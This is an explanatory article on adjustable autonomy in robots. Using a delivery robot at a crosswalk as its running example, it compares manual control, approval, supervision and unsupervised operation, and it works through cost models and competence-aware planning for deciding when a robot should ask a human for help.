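# Adjustable autonomy in robots: choosing between manual control, approval, supervision and acting alone

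## What does it mean for a robot's autonomy to be adjustable?

Adjustable autonomy is a robot's ability to change, while it works, how much it does by itself and how much a human does, approves or watches. Most machines lack this ability because their designers fix the division of labor in advance or give the user one switch between automatic and manual. *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars* (Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues, 1998), a NASA paper on rovers and life-support systems, reserved the term for systems that have many levels of autonomy and can move between them during operation.

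Mars rovers show why adjustable autonomy is useful. A radio signal can take up to 40 minutes to travel to Mars and back, which rules out steering a rover from Earth over a long mission. But no rover of the 1990s could travel alone for ten days, find interesting rocks and return safely. The NASA group also argued that a significant part of the development time and computing power of a fully autonomous system goes into situations the robot is unlikely to meet, so it is simpler to build one that can call a human.

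A "level" of autonomy can mean several things. Dorais and colleagues listed four: how complex the commands are, how many subsystems run by themselves, when the system may overrule a human, and how long it can go without one. A robot can score high on one of these and low on another. A narrower definition is the most useful for deciding when to involve a person, in which a level is a mode of operation defined by what the human must do while the robot acts.

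### Four levels at a crosswalk

A delivery robot carrying a parcel along a sidewalk reaches a busy crosswalk with no traffic light. It has cameras, a map and a radio link to a person in an office. It could cross in four ways.

Under manual control, a person drives the robot across the street with a joystick while watching the video feed. The robot's software can log the commands and that the crossing succeeded, but not whether its own plan would have worked. The weak points are the radio link and the camera view. *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy* (Goodrich, Olsen and colleagues, 2001) reports a lag of about half a second between the laptop and the robot over a wireless network. A car at 50 km/h travels about seven meters in that time. The robot also has to wait at the curb if nobody in the office is free to drive it.

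In approval-gated operation, the robot chooses when to cross, proposes it to a human, and waits for a yes. This gives the clearest signal of the four modes, an explicit yes or no about one action in one situation. The human can still be wrong, and even a correct yes can become outdated, since the gap in traffic that justified it may have closed before the robot moves. Commercial fleets use a similar method called remote assistance, in which a distant human gives advice or permission while the vehicle keeps control of its own driving.

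In supervised operation, the robot starts without waiting for approval, while a human watches and can override it, meaning take control partway through. The signal is now whether the human overrides the robot. The absence of an override is poor evidence that a crossing went well, since the supervisor may have been looking at another screen. Timing also matters, because stopping the robot in the middle of the road may leave it worse off than letting it continue.

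Unsupervised operation takes no human time, but nobody approves the robot's actions or watches to stop a mistake. The robot's only feedback is sensor data on whether it reached the far curb, so it could log a crossing as a success even if a driver had to brake hard.

Giving a robot more autonomy doesn't always reduce the human effort required. Approving a crossing might take a person two seconds, while supervising the whole crossing might take thirty.

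### Where the levels came from

The best-known scale of autonomy has ten steps and comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of how people control underwater vehicles and manipulator arms from a distance. The table paraphrases the version in *Autonomy*, an online survey of human-robot interaction, and matches each step to the nearest of the four crosswalk levels.

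| Step | What the computer does | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the human does it all | Manual control |
| 2–4 | Lists all the options, narrows them to a few, or suggests one | Manual control, with advice |
| 5 | Acts if the human approves | Approval-gated |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts | Between approval-gated and supervised |
| 7–9 | Acts, then informs the human always, on request, or when it sees fit | Unsupervised, with reporting |
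| 10 | Acts and ignores the human | Unsupervised |

The steps fit poorly in one place, because none covers a human who interrupts an action already under way, which is a supervisor's whole job at a crosswalk. This is probably because the steps describe who makes a decision, and only an action, such as a crossing, can be interrupted partway through.

A high level on Sheridan's scale does not imply a capable robot. A robot that drives blindly into traffic without consulting anyone is at level ten. Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz point out in *Autonomy Reconsidered* that Sheridan's levels assume some capability and specify a relationship, namely who is responsible for starting a behavior, stopping it or intervening in it.

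A single number for autonomy also doesn't show which parts of the job the robot does. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the job into four functions, each of which can have its own level: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The approval-gated robot, for example, does its own sensing and driving and leaves only the go/no-go choice to a person. *Autonomy* reports a related criticism from Miller and Parasuraman, that one level for a whole task is an average over its subtasks.

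Experimental evidence supports treating the functions separately. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, operators of a simulated control task benefited most when the machine carried out the actions, but only while everything worked. When the automation failed, operators who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well. Automating the choice among options lowered workload and raised operators' awareness of the situation, but improved performance only slightly. More automation can therefore help or hurt, depending on which function is automated and whether the machine fails.

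NASA built working systems with adjustable autonomy in the late 1990s. In *An Intelligent Software Architecture for Semi-autonomous Robot Control*, Kortenkamp, Burridge and colleagues describe a robot arm that maintained a mock experiment bay. A human pulled off a shielding blanket because the arm was not dexterous enough. The arm then undid the cover bolts, swapped a battery and held up crystals for a human expert to judge. By default, the software prompted the user before every basic step to choose whether the human or the robot should do it. The user could also take over everything or leave the rest of the job to the robot.

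Handing control back to the robot proved to be the awkward part, because the robot has no reliable record of what the human changed. The person may have forgotten a fastener that the robot's plan depends on or, more commonly, put a tool down at a slightly different angle. Kortenkamp and colleagues had the robot look for an object again with its cameras whenever the object's stored position was old or a movement had failed. The crosswalk robot has the same problem after a human steers it around a parked van and returns control, because it has to work out where it is before it moves.

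Goodrich and colleagues at Brigham Young University instead wanted one person to run several robots, and gave their robots five modes. In full autonomy, the robot wandered and built a map without human input. Goal-biased autonomy, still at an early design stage, would let the user mark places of interest or danger with icons on the map, which would attract or repel the robot without dictating its path. In waypoint mode, the robot followed points and arrows the human had laid out. "Intelligent teleoperation" was joystick driving with some protection against collisions. In the last mode, the robot was dormant.

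To compare the modes, the group drew a "neglect curve", which plots a robot's effectiveness against how long its operator has ignored it. A joystick-driven robot starts out highly effective but drops sharply almost at once. The wandering robot's effectiveness stays low but steady. A robot following waypoints stays fairly effective until it runs out of them. The group sketched these curves without data. In 2001 it had only planned the experiment, in which people would drive a robot around a building while counting down by sevens from 3,653. The idea is still useful because it ties the choice of autonomy level to how much attention the human can spare, as well as to how hard the robot's task is.

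### Who may change the level

In the Brigham Young system, only the operator could switch modes. Reinmund, Salvini and colleagues (2024), in *Variable Autonomy through Responsible Robotics*, call this human initiative. In system initiative the software makes the switch, and in mixed initiative either side can. Thirty of the 42 papers they reviewed defined adjustable autonomy, but under six different names, which makes the literature hard to search. Some authors use "adjustable" for changes a human makes and "adaptive" for changes the machine makes, while others use the two interchangeably.

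At the crosswalk, human initiative means the operator presses "take over" after spotting an ambulance. Under system initiative, the robot might detect unusually dense traffic and switch itself from acting unsupervised to requiring approval. Reinmund and colleagues still call it human initiative if the robot suggests a switch that the operator can decline. They cite one experiment, by Chiou and coworkers, in which mixed initiative led to better performance and lower workload than human initiative, though only for navigation in a simulated environment.

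"Mixed initiative" also has a second, looser meaning, which causes confusion. Goodrich and colleagues call a system mixed-initiative if the machine may start a task without an instruction and may also end one that the operator started. A robot can do both within a mode that only the human may change.

Lowering a robot's autonomy also differs from raising it. A robot can lower its own autonomy at any time by stopping and asking, but it can't make anyone answer. System initiative therefore removes the human from the decision to switch but still depends on a human who is available and paying attention.

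### Trading control and sharing it

At all four crosswalk levels, the human and the robot trade control, so at any moment either one or the other is moving the wheels. Sheridan and Verplank distinguish this from sharing control, where both work on the same task at the same time. In *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) describe two main kinds of sharing. In haptic shared control, a driver and a computer both push on one steering wheel, and the driver can feel the computer's push. In blended control, software combines their commands before they reach the wheels.

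In a second paper, *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy*, Crandall and Goodrich describe how to blend joystick commands with sonar readings. The joystick supplies an arrow with a weight of 1.4, and the seven sonar sensors closest to that direction can each add another. A sensor that finds open space beyond 65 inches pulls the robot toward it, one that detects something within 40 inches pushes the robot away, and readings in between have no effect. The robot heads in the direction of the sum. An obstacle 20 inches straight ahead contributes a push of 0.4, so a fully pressed joystick easily outweighs it. Because the sum alone does not guarantee safety, Crandall and Goodrich added a separate veto for any heading that would soon take the robot outside the space its sonars had found clear.

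Researchers still disagree about whether sharing control works better than trading it, and de Winter and colleagues debated the question among themselves. The argument for haptic sharing is that the driver stays involved and can catch the computer's errors, but an earlier review co-written by de Winter found only meager performance gains over manual driving. They agreed that sharing works better in moderately complex surroundings and trading in simple ones. But they also noted that only a few studies have tested the two side by side, so their conclusion looks more like a reasonable guess than a finding.

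### Why the driving levels don't settle the matter

The engineering standard for levels of automation in cars is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Its scale runs from Level 0, no automation, through driver assistance and partial, conditional and high automation to Level 5, full automation. In a limited sense, this is the kind of scale an adjustable robot would move along. The level belongs to the feature in use, so a car with several features can operate at different levels during one trip.

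The level, however, describes the role that the design assigns to each party. SAE International gives the example of a driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control, a Level 1 feature. That person is neglecting the role of driver but still has it, so the level stays the same. Levels 3 and 4 also differ in the roles they assign. A Level 3 design relies on a person who is ready to take over if the feature fails, while a Level 4 system has to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state, by itself.

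The standard is explicitly descriptive and imposes no requirements. It doesn't assign probabilities or values to outcomes, and it has no rule for switching. A regulator can use the fact that a vehicle has a Level 4 feature to determine who is responsible for what, but the vehicle's software can't use it to decide whether to go ahead at a particular junction in the rain or call someone.

### The planning theory behind a switch

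A rule for switching between levels of autonomy needs a model of what might happen next. The usual model describes each situation as a state, such as "at the curb", and lists the actions the robot can take there. Each action has a cost and a set of possible next states with their probabilities. A policy assigns an action to every state. A planner can make autonomy adjustable by including the level in the action, so that "cross unsupervised" and "cross with approval" are separate options. Competence-aware planning is one approach that builds on this.

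The robot also needs an objective. In a stochastic shortest path problem, the aim is to reach a goal state at the least expected cost, where "expected" means averaged over everything that chance might do. Write $V(s)$ for the lowest expected cost of getting from state $s$ to the goal. It is zero at the goal, and everywhere else it satisfies

$$V(s)=\min_a\Big[c(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big]$$

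For each action $a$, the robot adds the immediate cost $c$ to the expected cost of continuing from wherever it might land, then chooses the action with the smallest total. The problem is well posed if some policy is certain to reach the goal eventually and every policy that might never reach it accumulates unlimited cost. The second condition is needed because, if waiting had no cost, the robot would minimize its total by standing at the curb forever.

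Other objectives can produce that kind of behavior. Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz simulated a robot on a 17-by-17 grid that earned 2 points for reaching the far corner and lost 1 for moving toward a wall. Its moves went astray 60% of the time, and each step of delay reduced the value of future rewards by a tenth. The goal was at least 32 moves away, so reaching it was worth at most about 0.07 points at the start. The optimal policy was to stay near the starting corner and avoid the narrow passages. A stochastic shortest path planner would not choose this policy, because its objective penalizes never reaching the goal more than anything else.

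A model of the crosswalk needs only three states: at the curb, stranded in the road, and across, which is the goal. The numbers in this example are invented. A stranded robot needs a human to drive it the rest of the way, which carries a penalty of 20. Crossing unsupervised from the curb carries a penalty of 1 and strands the robot one time in ten, so the expected penalty is 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 3. The robot can instead ask for approval. Suppose that each request carries an average penalty of 2, including the crossing if there is one, and that approved crossings always succeed. Suppose also that the human refuses half the time, which leaves the robot at the curb to ask again in fresh traffic. The expected total penalty of asking then satisfies $V = 2 + 0.5V$, so $V = 4$, and the best policy is to cross alone.

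If the chance of getting stranded doubles to 0.2 at rush hour, the expected penalty for crossing alone rises to 1 + 0.2 × 20 = 5. The penalty for asking is still 4, so the policy switches to asking. It makes this switch once the risk passes 0.15, but that threshold depends on the operator. If the operator refuses three out of four requests, the expected penalty for asking is 8, and the robot does better to cross alone until the risk passes 0.35.

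## When is human help worth what it costs?

At rush hour, the crosswalk robot's best choice depended on how often its operator refused. Refusals are only one part of the cost of help. The robot may also have to wait for an answer, and the helper spends time and effort and has to break off from other work. Switching control between robot and human takes time and can go wrong. People also grow reluctant if a robot asks too often, so asking now can make help harder to get later.

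For a single decision in isolation, a robot should ask for help if the harm it expects to avoid outweighs the drawbacks of getting help. Most of the difficulty is in finding realistic numbers for this comparison, since the arithmetic is easy.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

An early version of the calculation comes from office software. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. The program could open the calendar, ask first, or do nothing.

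Suppose that opening a wanted calendar gains the user $B$ compared with doing nothing, and that opening an unwanted one loses the user $C$. If $g$ is the probability that the user wants it, acting beats doing nothing when $gB > (1-g)C$, or

$$g > \frac{C}{B+C}$$

If an unwanted calendar is three times as bad as a wanted one is good, the program should act only when $g$ is above 75%. The program can also ask first. A needless question usually annoys people less than a needless action, but asking slows down a user who did want the calendar. There are therefore normally two thresholds. The program does nothing below the lower one, asks between them and acts above the upper one. If questions are annoying enough, it should never ask.

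The thresholds depend on the situation. An unwanted action does more harm when the user is absorbed in something else, so the program should then require a higher probability that the user wants the action. Horvitz let users assign a value to each outcome or set the two thresholds directly, and used defaults if they did neither.

A robot's helper can also be wrong. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) models a robot arm that has just failed at a task and can either apply a repair based on its own diagnosis or first ask a person what went wrong. The right repair costs 1, a wrong one adds 10, and a question costs 3. The simulated person gives the right answer 80% of the time, an unhelpful one 15% of the time and a wrong one 5% of the time. If the robot's own diagnosis is right with probability $d$, acting costs $11-10d$ on average and asking costs $6-1.5d$. The cost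 of asking depends on $d$ because the robot falls back on its own diagnosis after an unhelpful answer.

The two costs are equal when $d$ is about 59%, so a robot whose diagnoses are right 40% of the time should ask and one whose diagnoses are right 80% of the time should act. This threshold rises to 82% if the price of a question is 1 and drops to 24% if it is 6. At a price of 10, the robot should never ask.

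Sometimes a robot can get the information it needs more easily from its own sensors than from a person. When the simulated arm dropped an object, a simple classifier could identify the cause from the arm's force readings 99% of the time, while no classifier Pathak and Krishna tried on camera images was right more than 55% of the time. A robot in that position should check its sensors before interrupting anyone.

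### Where the prices come from

Planners often use a preset cost for human help. In *Synergistic Scheduling of Learning and Allocation of Tasks in Human-Robot Teams* (2022), a domain expert supplies the costs of robot work and human work. *Respect Your Emotion* (2019) assigns a fixed cost to having an operator check what a search robot has detected, although its one operator helps one robot at a time while the others wait. A few groups have tried to measure parts of the cost with real people.

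*Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming* (Mannem, Macke and colleagues, 2023) tested how a robot's questions affect the people it helps. Thirty students walked to a workstation while holding ten words in memory, and a robot had to bring each of them the right pen. In 450 trials, it asked where the student was going. The students remembered about 75% of the words whether or not the robot asked, but they rated it as less helpful when it did, even though it always brought the correct pen. Each exchange lasted about five seconds, and the trial without questions always came first, so the result may not carry over to longer interruptions or harder work.

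Physical effort can also deter people from helping. When Yu, Hoggenmüller and Tomitsch tested how a street robot should ask passers-by for help, two participants declined to push it free because of the effort (*Encouraging Bystander Assistance for Urban Robots*, 2024).

*To Ask or Not To Ask* (Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough attempt to measure how much a robot's questions burden people. The robot picks up food with a fork for people who can't feed themselves, and the person it is feeding can tell it how to skewer an unfamiliar item. In an online study, a simulated robot interrupted participants every minute or two, often during another task such as transcribing a video. It asked them to name a food, draw a box around it or explain why an attempt had failed. After each question, participants rated the mental demand, time pressure and effort, which the researchers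 combined into a workload score, normally between 0 and 1.

The average workload score was 0.36 among 89 people without mobility limitations and 0.40 among a group of 14 people with such limitations and three occupational therapists who imitated them. The researchers used these ratings to build a model that predicts the workload of the next question from its type and the questions before it. The robot compares a pessimistic estimate of its best way to skewer the food with an optimistic estimate of its second-best way. It asks for help if the second estimate exceeds the first by more than the predicted workload times an adjustable weight.

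The group then tested a real robot arm with 19 people, one of whom had multiple sclerosis. Each plate held one piece of banana, one of carrot and one of cantaloupe, and the robot had three attempts at each.

| Robot's rule | Questions per plate | Bites picked up, out of 3 | Change in workload score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 2.00 | −0.02 |
| Ask selectively | 1.74 | 2.53 | +0.21 |
| Always ask | 3 | 2.68 | +0.39 |

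The robot gained about 0.3 of a bite for each question it asked under the selective rule. The extra questions under the "always ask" rule gained it only about 0.12 of a bite each, largely because it could usually manage carrot and cantaloupe alone.

The estimates of how much a request burdens the user look unreliable, though. In simulation, the robot asked for help with 87% of the foods when it used workload data from people without limitations, but only 33% when it used data from people with limitations, even though the groups' average workload scores differed by just 0.04. The participant with multiple sclerosis reported low workload under all three rules. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that this person may find requests less of a burden because they often ask other people for help.

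### How willingness to help wears out

Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning*, used an online office game to study people's reluctance to help a robot. Each of 140 people played an IT administrator who moved between rooms, often against a deadline. A mail robot sometimes asked to follow them to a room it couldn't find. Across 1,260 requests, people led the robot to the right room 29.3% of the time, clicked "can't help" 21.3% of the time and ignored it 45.3% of the time.

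The group fitted a formula to these responses. Its coefficients imply that a person of average helpfulness with no deadline helps about 49% of the time, however often the robot has asked. Under the tightest deadline, that falls to about 7% if the robot asked at one of their last five encounters, and to under 1% if it asked at all five. So frequent requests make people less likely to help only when they are busy. Differences between people have just as large an effect. With no deadline, someone one standard deviation below average in helpfulness helps about 8% of the time, and someone one standard deviation above helps about 92%.

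In a second study with 100 people, the robot used the formula to decide when to ask. It earned 1 point for each correct room and lost 0.2 points per request. It averaged 2.74 points, against 1.87 for a robot that ignored differences between people and 1.80 for one that ignored deadlines and its own past requests. It also asked less often than either. The group chose the 0.2 penalty because in simulation every robot always asked when the penalty was 0 and never asked when it was 1. The experiments measured how likely people are to help, but neither they nor the penalty measured how much of a burden helping is.

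A robot that learns who is helpful will also tend to keep asking the same people. Nanavati and colleagues warn that this could burden women disproportionately and suggest penalizing the robot for asking one person repeatedly.

People who are reluctant to help can also change their minds quickly. In one trial in *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025), a person turned down two requests in a row, and the robot's estimate of their willingness to help fell to 5%. The robot then explained that it couldn't use scissors. The person agreed to the next two requests, and the estimate rose to 80%.

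A request for help can reduce the helper's workload. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, had 20 people supervise a four-legged Spot robot exploring an outdoor site while they checked its photos of detected objects. Without alerts, participants scored 51.5 on a standard workload questionnaire and the robot covered 569 square meters in ten minutes. Alerts based on fixed thresholds, such as the robot moving less than four centimeters in twelve seconds, cut workload to 43.8 and raised coverage slightly, to 596 square meters.

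The best results came from a rule the robot had learned from earlier missions, which favored asking for help when it was unlikely to make progress alone and a human was likely to help. Alerts dropped from 17.0 to 10.7 per session, workload fell to 39.5 and coverage rose to 678 square meters. With either kind of alert, the robot took roughly 11 to 14 seconds on average to get going again, a rough measure of waiting and switching time combined. Workload probably fell because people without alerts had to keep checking on the robot themselves. How much a request burdens someone therefore depends on what they would otherwise be doing, and watching the robot constantly takes a lot of effort.

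### Comparing all four levels

The crosswalk robot can compare its four levels of autonomy once each kind of help has a numerical penalty. All figures in this example are illustrative. Let $p$ be the probability that the crossing fails if the robot acts alone, and let a failure carry a penalty of 200.

- Unsupervised operation costs $200p$ on average.
- In supervised operation, watching costs 1. The supervisor's catch rate, meaning the share of the robot's would-be failures that the human stops in time, is 80%. Each catch costs 10. The total is $1 + 0.8p \times 10 + 0.2p \times 200 = 1 + 48p$.
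- In approval-gated operation, a request costs 2, which includes the robot's wait for an answer. The human refuses 99% of the crossings that would have failed, and each refusal costs 13 because the human then takes over. The total is $2 + 0.99p \times 13 + 0.01p \times 200 = 2 + 14.87p$.
- Manual control costs 10 regardless of $p$, on the assumption that the human never fails.

| Chance of failure alone | Unsupervised | Supervised | Approval-gated | Manual | Cheapest |
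|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 1.24 | 2.07 | 10 | Unsupervised |
| 2% | 4.00 | 1.96 | 2.30 | 10 | Supervised |
| 10% | 20.00 | 5.80 | 3.49 | 10 | Approval-gated |
| 60% | 120.00 | 29.80 | 10.92 | 10 | Manual |

Acting alone has the lowest cost until $p = 1/152$, or about 0.7%, where its cost equals that of supervision. Supervision then has the lowest cost up to about 3%, approval up to about 54%, and manual control above that. Approval has a wide range because its 99% catch rate makes its cost rise slowly as the crossing gets riskier.

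The value of supervision depends much more on how reliable the human is. If the supervisor catches only 50% of failures, the cost of supervision becomes $1 + 105p$, and it is the lowest-cost level only when $p$ is between about 1.05% and 1.11%. With a catch rate below about 49%, it is never the lowest-cost level. At a risk of 2%, a planner that assumes a catch rate of 80% when the true rate is 50% would choose supervision, which would cost 3.10 per crossing, compared with 2.30 for approval.

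The example favors approval by assuming that the human never refuses a crossing that would have gone well. If the human wrongly refuses one in ten of those crossings, the cost of approval rises to $3.3 + 13.57p$, and supervision has the lower cost until the risk reaches about 6.7% instead of 3%. An overcautious approver can therefore make a level with weaker protection the lower-cost choice.

### When an override pays

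So far, a supervisor who spots a problem in time always gets control. Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, allowed for overrides that fail. Let $V_A$ be the expected future cost if the robot keeps control and $V_H$ the expected future cost if the human has it. An attempt to take over costs $h$ and succeeds with probability $q$, so its expected cost is

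$$h + qV_H + (1-q)V_A$$

Leaving the robot alone costs $V_A$. Subtracting one from the other shows that the attempt pays only if

$$V_A - V_H > \frac{h}{q}$$

A takeover is worthwhile when the advantage of human control is greater than the cost of the takeover divided by its probability of success. If a takeover costs 3 units and succeeds 90% of the time, the advantage has to exceed about 3.3 units. If it succeeds only 30% of the time, the advantage has to exceed 10. A small problem may therefore justify an intervention by an alert operator with a good connection but not by a distracted one with a bad connection.

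Dividing by $q$ assumes that a failed attempt to take over costs the human as much as a successful one. That makes sense for an operator who stops other work, picks up the joystick and finds that the link is down. But Banik and Hovakimyan mostly describe $q$ as the human's inclination to intervene, and the assumption fits that reading less well because someone who never tries to take over spends no effort on it. If only successful takeovers have a cost, $q$ cancels out and the advantage only has to exceed $h$.

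They tested their method on a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, that had to descend to a target altitude in three seconds. No people took part. The "human" was a second controller that corrected errors faster but at greater expense, with a success probability that the researchers set at 0.3, then 0.7, then 0.4 as the flight went on. Over 1,000 runs, the average total cost was 40.5 with optimal switching, 43.2 with the "human" always in control and 45.6 with the autonomous controller always in control. Optimal switching was therefore 6% and 11% cheaper. (The paper's conclusion gives 35% and 47%, which contradicts its own results table.)

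A simpler rule, which called in the "human" whenever the drone was too far off target, did worst of all at 55.3. It ignored the cost of switching and the chance that a takeover would fail. The gains from optimal switching are modest, considering that the planner had exact values for every cost and probability, which no real planner would have.

### Should some harms have a price at all?

The most contentious number in the crosswalk example is the 200 assigned to a failure. It may be reasonable if the worst outcome is a late parcel. If the robot could cause a fatal crash, many people would object to putting that harm on the same scale as an operator's time and want a hard limit on the risk instead.

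The example partly supports this objection. If the choice depends on prices alone, the robot crosses unsupervised at a risk of 0.5%, and a fleet making 10,000 such crossings a day would have about 50 failures a day. The accepted risk also rises when staff are busy. If the costs of supervision and approval both quadruple at rush hour, the robot crosses alone at any risk below 2.6%, up from 0.7%. People on the road, who have no say in this, would face nearly four times the risk because the office was short of operators.

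One answer is that the price put on a death was too low. At a price of a million, the robot would seek supervision once the risk passed about 1.25 in a million. But showing that a robot's risk is that low, at the usual 95% confidence level, would take around 2.4 million crossings without a failure. Until then, the robot's decision would depend on a guess about the risk.

Horvitz pointed out that anyone who sets a threshold directly is still implicitly assuming values for the outcomes. A company that bans unsupervised crossings above a risk of 0.1%, for example, is acting as if a failure cost 1,260 instead of 200. The robot also needs a way to choose among the levels of autonomy that such a limit permits.

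A planner can first rule out every level of autonomy that exceeds the limit on failures, then choose the cheapest of the rest. Suppose no more than one crossing in 1,000 may end in a failure that nobody stops. Acting alone meets that limit if the risk of failure on a crossing is at most 0.1%. Supervision, which lets a fifth of failures through, meets it up to a risk of 0.5%, and approval meets it up to 10%.

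| Change of level | Prices alone | Prices with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised to supervised | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Supervised to approval-gated | 3% | 0.5% |
| Approval-gated to manual | 54% | 10% |

At a risk of 2%, the limit moves the robot from supervision to approval. This adds 0.34 to the expected cost and cuts unstopped failures from 4 in 1,000 crossings to 1 in 5,000. Higher staff costs can still affect the robot's choice within the limit, but they no longer make it accept more risk than the limit permits.

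The combination seems better than prices alone wherever people outside the company could get hurt, but its limit on probability is no safer than the estimate of $p$ behind it. Rules based on the situation are cruder but don't need that estimate. For example, a company could forbid unsupervised crossings of any road with fast traffic, whatever the robot's estimate. Jiang and colleagues cite a related approach by Xie and coworkers, in which a system asks for help in states it might not be able to reverse.

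A limit can also leave the robot with no permitted option, for instance when the risk is 20% and nobody is free to drive. The robot can wait at the curb, but waiting in the middle of the road is risky, so the limit has to apply before the robot sets off.

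## How does a planner choose a level for each step of a task?

The burden of getting human help at a crosswalk affects which route a robot should take, so the robot should compare its levels of autonomy before it sets off. If it waits until it reaches the curb, it may already have taken the wrong street.

Suppose the delivery robot can reach a customer by two routes. The short route has a travel cost of 10, plus whatever the crosswalk adds. A detour over a footbridge has a cost of 14 and never requires help. With the cost figures already given, approval is the lowest-cost way to cross when the chance of failure is 5%, and it adds 2.74. The short route then totals 12.74, so the robot should take it and ask for approval at the curb. At a 50% chance of failure, approval still has the lowest cost but adds 9.4. The short route then totals 19.4, so the robot should take the detour.

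A robot that picked the shortest route first and a level afterward would choose correctly in the 5% case, but in the 50% case its cost would be 5.4 higher than necessary. The two routes have the same cost at a risk of about 13.5%, but this threshold depends on what help is available. If the office is empty at night, the robot can only cross unsupervised, and the detour has the lower cost once the risk passes 2%. A limit of one unstopped failure per 1,000 crossings also changes the threshold. Above a risk of 10%, this limit rules out approval and leaves manual control at a cost of 10, so the robot switches to the detour at 10% instead of 13.5%.

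The robot often has to choose a route before it knows the risk. If it can't turn back, and the risk at the crosswalk will be 5% in light traffic or 50% in heavy traffic, the detour is better once the chance of heavy traffic passes about 19%. The equation for $V(s)$ in a stochastic shortest path problem accounts for this, because the value of each street includes the expected cost of any help the robot will need farther along it.

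### The parts of a competence-aware system

*Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) extends that equation to cover levels of autonomy and human responses. Its domain model is an ordinary stochastic shortest path problem that describes the robot without the human. The paper adds an autonomy model (the levels, when the robot may use them and their costs) and a feedback model (how the human responds).

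| Symbol | What it gives | Example at the crosswalk |
|---|---|---|
| $T$ | Chance of each next state if the robot acts alone | 90% across, 10% stranded |
| $C$ | Cost of the action itself | Time and battery charge |
| $\kappa$ | Autonomy profile: the levels the robot may use | No unsupervised crossing in snow |
| $\mu$ | Cost of operating at a level | Waiting for a free operator |
| $\lambda$ | Feedback profile: chance of each human response | The operator refuses half of all requests |
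| $\rho$ | Cost to the human | Time away from other work |
| $\tau_H$ | Chance of each next state if the human takes over | Nearly always across |

The human can approve, refuse, override or do nothing. *Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022), a longer version of the work, restricts feedback to simple signals like these so that the robot can interpret them without ambiguity. The human cost $\rho$ can include effort and stress as well as time.

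For a simulated car, the group set the human cost at 10 for manual control, 2 for approval, 1 for supervision and 0 for unsupervised operation, the same basic values as in the crosswalk example. A refusal added another 3 to the cost, and an override added another 10.

If the robot knew $\lambda$ and $\tau_H$ exactly, choosing levels would be a standard planning problem. In practice it has to estimate both from experience with its human.

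### What happens at each level

The chosen level determines how the robot's abilities and the human's responses combine. The chance of reaching state $s'$ after attempting action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\bar T(s')=\begin{cases}\tau_H(s,a,s') & \text{manual control}\\[2pt] \lambda(\text{yes})\,T(s,a,s')+\lambda(\text{no})\,[s'=s] & \text{approval-gated}\\[2pt] \lambda(\text{none})\,T(s,a,s')+\lambda(\text{override})\,\tau_H(s,a,s') & \text{supervised}\\[2pt] T(s,a,s') & \text{unsupervised}\end{cases}$$

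Under manual control, the result depends only on where the human takes the robot. In approval-gated operation, the robot acts as usual if the human approves and otherwise stays where it is. The square bracket equals 1 if $s'$ is the current state and 0 otherwise. In supervised operation, the robot's probabilities apply unless the human overrides it, in which case the human's apply. In unsupervised operation, only the robot's probabilities apply.

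Suppose the robot gets stranded on one crossing in ten, the operator approves half of its requests, a supervisor overrides 20% of crossings, and a human in control always gets the robot across. The equation then gives these outcomes for a single attempt:

| Level | Across | Stranded | Still at the curb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual control | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Approval-gated | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| Supervised | 92% | 8% | 0% |
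| Unsupervised | 90% | 10% | 0% |

The 2022 version changes two details. An approved action runs under supervision, so the human can still override it. A human who happens to be in the car may also override unsupervised driving, although the group expects this to happen rarely or never.

The supervised line multiplies the chance of no override by the robot's usual odds, which is right only if the supervisor's overrides are unrelated to how the crossing is going. A good supervisor intervenes when it is going badly. Suppose the robot alone would fail on 10% of crossings, and the supervisor catches 80% of those failures and makes no needless overrides. The supervisor would then override 8% of crossings, and 2% would end in failure, but the equation puts failures at 92% of 10%, or 9.2%. The equation undervalues a discerning approver in the same way.

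A designer can fix this by including whatever the human reacts to in the state description. Suppose the robot always fails if a van is approaching, which happens one time in ten, and never fails otherwise. If "at the curb, van approaching" and "at the curb, road clear" are separate states, and the supervisor overrides 80% of crossings in the van state, the equation gives the correct failure rate of 2%. Without this distinction, the planner would calculate little benefit from supervision and might not choose it.

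Refusals raise a similar difficulty, because the equation lets the robot ask again after a no as though the next answer were independent of the last. That makes sense if the operator refused because of a passing truck, but an operator who refused because of ice will probably refuse again. In the group's simulation, the car had to choose a different action after a refusal.

### Adding up the costs

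The planner also needs to combine three kinds of cost. The simplest way is a weighted sum,

$$\bar C = w_1 C + w_2\,\mu + w_3\,\rho$$

in which the weights express how much an operator's effort matters compared with the robot's time and energy. Raising $w_3$ makes the robot accept longer detours to avoid bothering people. Another possibility is to look for policies that are Pareto-efficient, meaning that no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. *Pareto efficiency in synthesizing shared autonomy policies with temporal logic constraints* (2014) takes that approach to switching control between an operator and a robot. It postpones the question of weights, since someone still has to pick one policy from the efficient set.

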